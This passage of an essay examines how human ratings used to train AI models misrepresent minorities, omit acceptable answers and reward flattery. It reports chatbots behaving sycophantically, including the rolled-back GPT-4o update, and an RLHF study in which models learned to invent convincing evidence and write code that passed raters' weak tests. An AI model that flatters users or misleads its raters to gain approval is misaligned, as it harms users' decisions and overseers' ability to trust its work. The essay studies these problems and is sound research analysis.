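No counting rule can make up for a missing answer, because the problem arises before anyone votes. What counts as misrepresentation also depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' judgment, those who supply evidence and those who have authority.

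### When the majority overrules the people affected

In 2021, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz warned in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that majority voting can underrepresent some social groups and pass the resulting bias on to models. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argued in *When the Majority Is Wrong* (2023) that if a statement targets a group that makes up a minority of the raters, the majority may be systematically wrong about it, and that predicting the target group's own ratings recovers information lost in the vote. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, goes further and calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination that typically favors a Western, White, male perspective. The review collects other people's findings, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

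Measuring how often majority labels go wrong, and for whom, requires many raters per item and a record of who they are. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides both. In one part of the dataset, 104 US raters judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" to a possible harm made the rating "unsafe". The researchers aimed for equal numbers across age and racial groups. After they removed 19 other raters for poor work, the remaining 104 included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

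In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Of all 104 raters, 61 called it unsafe, so the majority label agrees with most of the Black raters. That result depends on the racial makeup of the pool. At the same rates, only 41% of raters in a pool that was 85% White and 15% Black would have called the reply unsafe.

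Most developers use three to five raters per item, which makes the label less predictable. A majority of five raters drawn from the full pool would choose "unsafe" about 66% of the time. That figure would be 84% for five Black raters and 25% for five White raters.

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual. They also fitted a statistical model to all 1,340 DICES conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India, allowing for the fact that some raters are stricter and some conversations worse than others. Race alone had no clear effect on ratings once they held the other traits constant. Race combined with gender did. South Asian women were considerably more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, while East Asian women were an estimated 54% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. (Age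 also mattered, but the paper describes the effect as running in both directions, with older raters giving fewer "safe" ratings in one place and fewer "unsafe" ones in another.)

Letting race interact with the other traits increased the variation explained by the model's general variables only from 28% to 30%. One of those variables is the round of data collection, which isn't a rater trait. Group membership therefore affects safety ratings but only weakly predicts any one person's ratings.

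People in a narrowly defined group may agree with each other more than people in a broad one. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.03 for Generation Z raters as a whole but 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters. A developer who checks the labels only against broad categories such as age or gender could therefore miss a smaller group that consistently disagrees with the labels.

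### Whose judgments disappear

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the opinions that a majority vote removes from DICES. They described each conversation by its features, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. They then learned simple rules predicting which combinations of features each demographic group would call unsafe, and compared these with rules learned from the overall majority label.

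Most groups had distinct rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the majority called safe. Some differences between groups were quite specific. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest, millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. Raters with a college education objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which they may have taken as medical advice, while those with less education called it safe.

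However, small groups will often disagree with the overall majority by chance. If 45% of the pool calls a conversation unsafe, a random group of 13 raters, the size of the multiracial group, would still have a majority for "unsafe" about a third of the time. Comparing each demographic group with random groups of the same size would show how much of the disagreement comes from the demographic trait.

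Some of the disagreement also came from misunderstanding the task, which was to judge the chatbot's last reply. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the *user* had written something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely, so overruling them was correct. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions didn't settle. Oesterling and colleagues recommend clearer instructions to prevent the misunderstanding and a clearer policy on changing the subject.

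They also suggest adding each underrepresented group's rules to the majority's, so that a system flags whatever any of these groups considers harmful. The added rules can only make a conversation count as more unsafe, so the method can't detect groups for whom the majority is too strict. Excessive strictness is also a problem in moderation, where outsiders may label speech as abuse when people are reclaiming a slur or joking among themselves.

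In the lynching example, overruling Black raters would not misrepresent the designers' values if the raters' job was to apply the designers' policy and the designers considered the reply safe. Overruling them would probably be an error if the developer wanted to know whether the reply could hurt Black users, since Black raters are likely to have better evidence about that. For a developer studying public opinion, either label would hide a gap of 34 percentage points. Where raters have authority, Black raters would have a stronger complaint if they regularly lost votes about racism. Coyne thinks the evidence and authority roles may justify giving extra weight to members of a minority group, but the extension role probably wouldn't.

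### Where offensive speech becomes hate speech

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied a harder labeling task. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, in which three raters labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on almost half of the posts in the training set. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

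The researchers conclude that people set different thresholds for hate. The 42.6% figure supports this only weakly, because the other 545 contested posts had at least one vote for "normal", so raters more often disagreed about whether a post was harmful at all. Raters disagreed on 68% of posts labeled offensive, 51% of those labeled hate speech and 36% of those labeled normal. But "offensive" lies between the other two labels, so a rater slightly too strict or too lenient will disagree with the majority most often on posts in that category.

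Better evidence comes from the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels. The researchers measured the overlap between two raters by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. On posts that split between hate speech and offensive, 58% of the pairs who chose different labels had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose different labels (0.59) as for pairs who chose the same one (0.57). Most of these raters had evidently read the post and noticed the same things, but they may have understood "hate speech" differently because nobody had defined it well enough.

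A language model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the posts where raters agreed and 58% of the contested ones. When it was wrong about posts that were borderline between hate speech and offense, its average confidence was 71%. Training on vote shares reduced this confidence to 65%, and modeling each rater separately reduced it to 50%, but neither improved accuracy on contested posts.

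Accuracy is a strange measure here because the researchers counted the majority label as correct while arguing that it isn't reliable. If two thirds of all potential raters would give a post its majority label, a new panel of three would reproduce it only 74% of the time. Even people couldn't match the labels on contested posts very well, so part of the fall in accuracy from 80% to 58% comes from the labels themselves.

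The study covers one dataset and one family of models (BERT, an older language model). The data don't include the raters' demographics, so they can't show whether the outvoted raters belonged to the groups under attack. They also can't show whether those raters would vote the same way again. If the raters were applying a platform's own definition of hate speech, a label would misrepresent the platform whenever it departed from that definition, and the best remedy would be a clearer definition. If they were reporting public opinion, three votes are too few to distinguish a nearly even split from a clear majority. If the raters' own judgments had authority, the data could show whether the same raters were repeatedly outvoted, because they record who gave each label.

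### When the raters are the wrong people

Many datasets have no majority vote to criticize because only one person rated each prompt. In those cases, the choice of raters matters even more. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared their own dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | Raters per prompt |
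|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 169,352 | 115 | None | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 473, in the US and UK | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 2,215, in five countries | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The raters of the Anthropic data made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's habits could affect many labels. More comparisons from the same people would make the data more precise without making the pool more representative.

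A developer can't easily know what another pool of raters would have said, but MultiPref allows a direct comparison because two ordinary crowd raters and two screened experts judged each of its pairs. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), an independent researcher's paper from August, compares the two pools. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so a majority within a pool often depends on how the analyst breaks ties. The paper therefore focuses on the 2,885 pairs, 28% of the total, where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd raters.

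The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie. Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because unanimous pairs are probably easier to judge. When Jha included all the pairs, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Results were similar in MT-Bench, another dataset, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

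These differences could arise even if expertise had no effect. Suppose all raters were of one kind and wanted the same answer, but each independently picked the other one 18% of the time. When two pairs of these raters each agreed on a winner, the pairs would still pick opposite winners on 9.2% of items. To measure how much the choice of pool adds, Jha would need to compare two pairs from the same pool, and MultiPref has too few raters per item for that. The paper shows that hiring another four people could reverse many labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hiring experts.

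DICES has stronger evidence of a difference between rater pools. In-house safety experts, who also define the guidelines for raters, labeled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd majority on 34% of them. The experts were stricter on 30% of the conversations, calling them unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and the crowd was stricter on only 4%. Random mistakes would be unlikely to run so heavily in one direction, and the crowd's majority is fairly stable with about a hundred raters per conversation. However, the conversations were deliberately provocative, so experts and the crowd may disagree less often in everyday use.

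### Why a ranking can stay the same when its labels change

The expert and crowd pools in MultiPref disagreed on many labels but ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Reversals in a chatbot's favor canceled most of those against it. Switching from experts to the crowd changed each chatbot's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

Two neighbors in a ranking trade places when the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimated that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A pair 11 points apart is then practically certain to keep its order, while a pair 0.8 points apart has a 38% chance of swapping. MultiPref contains one pair of each kind. A ranking with more chatbots has smaller gaps and more pairs that could swap. If the chatbots were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one would change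 places is

| Number of chatbots | Gap between neighbors | Chance of any change in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

Jha trusts this calculation partly because resampling the real data for six chatbots also gave 28%. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the real chatbots were not evenly spaced. If one pair had a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any change must be at least 38%, and using all the actual gaps raises it to about 60%. The general point still holds, because closer competitors are easier to reorder. But most changes would be small. On the same assumptions, about 13 of the 190 pairs in a ranking of 20 would change order, mostly pairs of chatbots that were already close.

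A developer who only wants to know which of six chatbots people like best may therefore be able to use either pool. But a reward model is trained on the individual labels, and reversals may not cancel out for a particular kind of prompt. Jha suggests that reward models inherit the pool's preferences but didn't train any to test this.

Jha tested three open models as AI judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, by giving them the same pairs in both orders. Among pairs where a judge gave the same answer in both orders, all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. So a claim such as "our judge agrees with humans 80% of the time" depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

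This lean toward the crowd is small, and including inconsistent cases reduced it to between 2 and 4 points. For two of the judges, the margin of error extended to zero. The judges reversed their preference on 24–45% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so order mattered much more than the choice of human pool. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned from crowd ratings during training but has no evidence of where those ratings came from.

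Designers who want raters to judge as they would don't need a representative pool. For them, the 34% of DICES labels on which the crowd overruled the in-house experts are errors, assuming that the experts speak for the designers. Expertise helps with factual questions but matters much less if the question is what the public likes. Nobody selected either MultiPref pool to resemble the public, so neither is ideal for that question, and neither would have much claim to authority.

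### When more than one answer is acceptable

In a comparison, raters choose the better answer, so one answer usually wins even if they would be happy with either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure how often this happens. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date can be reasonable, depending on what the person asking means, but a single winning label keeps only one.

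The researchers took topics from Malaysian online discussions and had language models write 107 usable prompts and three answers to each. Twenty Malaysians of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds judged the answers, with three people assigned to each prompt. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, rather than choosing a favorite. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79.4%), at least two answers each had majority support, meaning that two or more of the three raters accepted them. On 21 prompts, one answer had majority support, and on one prompt, none did.

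That count is correct, but it would be almost the same if raters had accepted answers at random. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judgment independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, an answer would get at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and 80% of prompts would have two or more such answers. The 79.4% therefore follows from how often raters accepted answers overall, and doesn't show that different answers appealed to different cultural perspectives.

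Chua and colleagues considered whether raters were simply accepting everything. They found that raters who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority, and that 71–100% of each rater's choices had majority support. But random acceptance would also produce a high rate, because if one rater accepted an answer, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the other two did, which is enough for a majority. The raters' written explanations are better evidence that they had reasons for their choices. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, raters accepted one answer for its practical advice and another because it weighed moral principle against career obligations.

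Choosing a single winner also made some answers look much less popular than they were. Answers in the third position won only 14 of the 107 prompts but had majority support on 73. Part of the gap comes from ties, since 44 prompts had no unique winner and the analysts had to pick one.

Discarding a second acceptable answer does not necessarily harm anyone. In all four examples the researchers describe in detail, including the Gaza one, every rater accepted the winner. A chatbot that always gave the winning answer would be less varied but would satisfy all three raters. The loss matters more if the winner has two votes and the third rater accepts the runner-up but not the winner. Strong optimization can also magnify the loss.

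If designers find both answers acceptable, picking one represents their judgment well enough. On a factual question such as the date of Malaysia's independence, a label that treats 1963 as simply wrong is a mistake. A developer who wants to know what Malaysians find acceptable can't learn it from a single winner, because a rejected answer and a popular second choice are recorded the same way. Raters with authority may legitimately settle on one of several acceptable answers, as legislatures often do. But they could fairly complain if the form forced them to choose one and the developer then assumed they had rejected the others.

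### When nobody offers the preferred answer

Some users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, religious raters can only choose the one they dislike least. Their votes may even agree with everyone else's, so kappa could be high even though the kind of answer they wanted was missing.

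Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people to investigate how often majority labels go wrong. The samples were nationally representative and came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers. Researchers had selected two answers to express opposite values and a third to express a compromise between them. The fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama model.

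Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions of values that political scientists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. The researchers excluded choices of the standard Llama answer and scored the rest 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the compromise and 1 for the secular or self-expression answer. They then averaged each person's scores. People varied widely within every country, with averages centered near the compromise.

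The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely in English. Almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more concerned with security than every model, or both.

This measures average leanings, and it doesn't mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers. Someone may choose a traditional answer because it is warmer or better written. Random clicking also produces an average near 0.5, so people with no real preference could often count as unmatched. The AI judge that scored the models' answers is a third source of error, since it agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. Still, the models' answers clustered so tightly that measurement error probably doesn't explain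 their shared lean.

The lean carries over into preference data. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, as developers commonly do, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably help, since this can change how a model phrases a view without changing the view.

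To fix this, the researchers asked one model for all four answers at once and told it to "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and with a survival-oriented one to 53%. The prompt named none of these values, so the models could express them but didn't by default.

To test whether variety helps training, the researchers built three datasets from PRISM's prompts. The first had answers drawn independently from a single Llama model, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had the deliberately varied answers, which also came from one model. For each of the four values, an AI judge picked the answers that expressed it better, and the researchers trained models on those choices. Training on either set of independently drawn answers barely increased how much the models expressed the target value. Models trained on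 the varied answers expressed it more than the original models did in about 70–90% of comparisons.

This test used no human preferences, and the same AI judge labeled the training data and scored the results. It shows that training can't teach a value that the candidate answers hardly ever express, but it doesn't show that people are happier with the resulting chatbots. The researchers did collect human choices for Community Alignment, where raters saw three varied answers and one standard Llama answer at the start of each conversation.

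Deliberately varying the answers also gives the developer, or the model that writes them, more influence over the vote. The range of answers depends on how the model interprets "diverse values", and almost half the sets still lacked a survival-oriented answer. Under the Borda count, adding an unusual answer can change which of the other answers wins. A developer could reduce both problems by letting some raters write the answer they wanted, although this would cost more than asking them to click on one.

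For designers who use raters to extend their own judgment, a missing religious answer is a problem only if they would have wanted it, and in that case they can write it themselves. On a factual question, if every candidate answer is wrong, raters can at best pick the least inaccurate one. A developer who wants to represent the public's preferences will misrepresent religious users in the bereavement example if the religious answer is missing, even with a perfect sample and a full record of the votes. The omission also undermines raters' authority, because whoever chooses the candidates has already decided which answers can win.

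## When raters agree and the reward is still wrong

Suppose a developer fixes all of these problems. The raters resemble the public, they repeat their choices when they see a pair again, and the candidate answers include everything people might want. The reward can still be wrong if nearly all the raters like an answer for a bad reason. If they score answers higher for flattering them, kappa will be high, repeat tests will show very consistent choices, and the reward model will learn to favor flattery. There may be no outvoted minority whose ratings could reveal the mistake.

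Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them even though an honest answer would serve them better.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

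OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

OpenAI established that the update included this signal and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but it only suspected that the signal had contributed. In an early assessment, it said it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI did not publish the signals' weights or a comparison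 with a model trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from user approval.

OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less cautious, stating as fact that too much focus on short-term feedback had made the model overly supportive and disingenuous. It also described thumbs data as a routine part of training, whereas the second post presented it as an additional signal in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, understood the second post to mean that OpenAI had used thumbs data as a reward for the first time. In a comment in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

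Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations also looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' unease. It launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

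Test users therefore favored a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. But OpenAI didn't publish the vote shares, so the users may have been nearly unanimous or only slightly in favor. The people who complained may also have been different from those who liked the model in the test, or the test users may have tired of the flattery later.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from a paid crowd's ratings because each answer usually has only one rater, the user it flatters. When an answer has only one rating, merging ratings can't discard a minority's votes, and a reward model trained for that user alone would only reinforce their taste for praise.

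OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testing, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates. The first post promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Blocking launches and testing for sycophancy would add evidence other than user approval. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and a user who has enjoyed months of flattery may report being very satisfied.

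### Do people rate flattery higher?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either supported or criticized that person's actions. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set either to validate or to disapprove. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

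| Experiment | People | Quality of the answers | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People who chatted with the sycophantic version also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again (+0.61). When participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", so asking raters to reward objectivity might not remove the bias.

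These experiments are good evidence that people give higher ratings to answers that take their side. They don't show whether people like praise or dislike criticism, because every participant got one or the other. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. The harm is also clearer in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody judged the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became more confident may have been right.

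In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so a preference for sycophancy was common but far from unanimous. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

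*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one small OpenAI model. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was left unchanged. When a simulated user pressed the model to change its answers on a test of truthfulness, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the unchanged one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. In two studies, 200 people each discussed policy with one version and 198 each used one for feedback on emails. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the unchanged one.

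But participants didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the unchanged model. They also discussed policy and emails rather than taking the truthfulness test, so they had little chance to notice which version was more accurate. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, although with about 50 people per version they could have missed a modest one.

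*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that people's appetite for flattery has limits. Its 1,500 participants made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or estimating probabilities. They decided alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with one made more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's initial leaning, and the modified one was 59 points more likely. People found the modified chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less interested in using it again. Despite its flattery, the ordinary chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. It moved their choices away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and made their answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

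People seem to penalize a chatbot for contradicting them more than they reward it for extra praise, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current products may already be near the level of validation users like best. That would limit how much flattery a model learns from user approval. But a reward model learns this limit only if its training data include answers that flatter too much. If raters have compared only mild flattery with none, the reward model may score extreme flattery even higher.

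The problem persists in newer products. According to Anthropic figures that Willison reproduced in May 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, two subjects that have no gold labels for correcting raters' judgments.

### Answers that look right

Qualities other than flattery can also win approval without making an answer better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, agreeable or long. In another 2023 study, a model trained on a reward learned from upvotes on a question-and-answer site wrote longer, lower-quality answers. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a study of novices solving technical problems, in which one participant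 brought a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic of two chatbots. The participant later rated that chatbot's reliability as low because it had disagreed.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches a model to exploit such weaknesses. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged the models' answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and everyone earned more for correct judgments.

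| Task | Reward learned from | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories | Votes on LMArena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easy tests, which imitate how raters check code | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

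Training barely made the answers more correct. When answering questions about stories, the trained models made up more believable evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that raters wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems in the code behind this experiment, which researchers often cite as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The training software cut each story, typically about 5,000 tokens long, to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, let it reason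 before answering and supplied the full text, training on the LMArena-based reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts, the newer model did barely better than chance.

Wen and colleagues reply, in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies also have to shorten texts. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters can't check every answer against a long document. That fairly describes some rating work, but their original paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention either limitation.

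The critics didn't repeat the human study, so the approval rates still show how easily those particular answers fooled people, but not that a properly informed model would learn to write such answers. The programming result is less vulnerable, since the software cut short only about a third of the problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. However, its reward came from two automatic tests, not human ratings. The general risk is still plausible, but developers can't tell from this experiment how large it is.

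### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their own prompt and asks which is better. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered its ranking in second place. The entry was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version developers could download. LMArena published a sample of the experimental version's winning answers, many of which were long, excited and full of emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimized for human preference, and it tightened its own rules. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

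LMArena had already developed a way to adjust for style. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the chatbots' scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure the style of their answers (length, headings, lists and bold type), and $\gamma$ is the effect of style on votes, which the site estimates from all its comparisons. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes between them. Without the adjustment, its score would be 0.41 higher than the other's. If a length difference of that size is usually worth 0.41 in the other votes, the adjustment removes the whole advantage.

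The adjustment lowered the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth. That version may have been a better chatbot than the downloadable one in other ways, but the formula doesn't count enthusiasm or emoji, and LMArena named tone as an important factor. The formula also doesn't distinguish between voters who are impressed by length and voters who find the extra detail useful. It would mark down the long answer to the necklace question in either case.

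The site has shown style-adjusted scores by default since May 2025. The adjustment changes the ranking but not the votes, which developers also use for training, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano. A reward model trained on the raw votes can still learn any bias they contain.

### Why more votes don't help

More ratings cancel out individual errors but not a bias that raters share, which breaks the independence condition of Condorcet's theorem.

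In the programming data from Wen and colleagues, raters' judgments had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct, and 0.63 with each other. If the raters had made independent errors, the correlation between their judgments would have been only 0.49², or 0.24, so they evidently made some of the same errors. Most raters wrote two or three simple tests with easy inputs, which may explain the shared errors, since they would all accept a program that failed only on hard inputs.

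Let $\rho$ be a single rater's correlation with the truth and $c$ the correlation between two raters. The average of $N$ similar raters then has a correlation with the truth of

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)\,c}}$$

| Number of raters | If their errors were independent | With the observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Five raters achieve most of the possible improvement, and a thousand more would add almost nothing. Voting can even make matters worse. At the rates in the first row of the experiment's results, a majority of five independent raters would have approved a wrong answer 33% of the time before training and 77% afterward, compared with 41% and 65% for a single rater. (This assumes that all wrong answers are equally convincing.)

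If every rater prefers the flattering answer, changing the voting rule won't help. That answer wins under majority voting, the Borda count and maximal lotteries, and every function in a pairwise calibrated set ranks it first. A distributional reward model would predict a high score with little spread for the flattering answer, so risk-averse scoring would favor it too. The Dawid-Skene method would reduce the weight of a rater who regularly resisted flattery. The surprisingly popular rule might help, but only if some raters know the truth and expect the others to miss it.

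### Better conditions for rating

These biases may shrink when raters have more time, training or help. In the story task, the gold labels came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, while the raters had three minutes to judge stories of perhaps 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read. Much of the false approval may therefore have come from the time limit. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and still made more mistakes, but they were also close to their limit. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time or the raters' skill, so their study doesn't show how much either would help.

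Expertise has a mixed record. The programmers had relevant experience and were still fooled. OpenAI's testers, who knew the company's written principles well, sensed a problem that hadn't shown up in the user tests, but they didn't identify it as sycophancy.

Asking a more specific question may be cheaper than hiring experts. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked to rate sycophancy itself scored highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. The novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* rated helpfulness and reliability instead, and largely failed to notice the sycophancy. A developer could collect both kinds of rating and subtract points for flattery, although mild flattery would be harder to detect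 than the exaggerated kind in such experiments.

AI assistance has worked in at least one setting. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who hadn't read a story answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time after two language models had debated the answer, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could use quotations that a program had checked against the story, which gave people some protection from invented evidence. Wen and colleagues warn that few researchers have tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant trained on the same votes as the chatbot might share the raters' bias.

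When a gold label exists, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding correctness. Models that Wen and colleagues trained this way gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. But there is no gold label for advice about a quarrel. A developer could ask weeks later whether the two people had made peace and whether the user still thought the advice was good, but would have to decide how much weight to give each answer.

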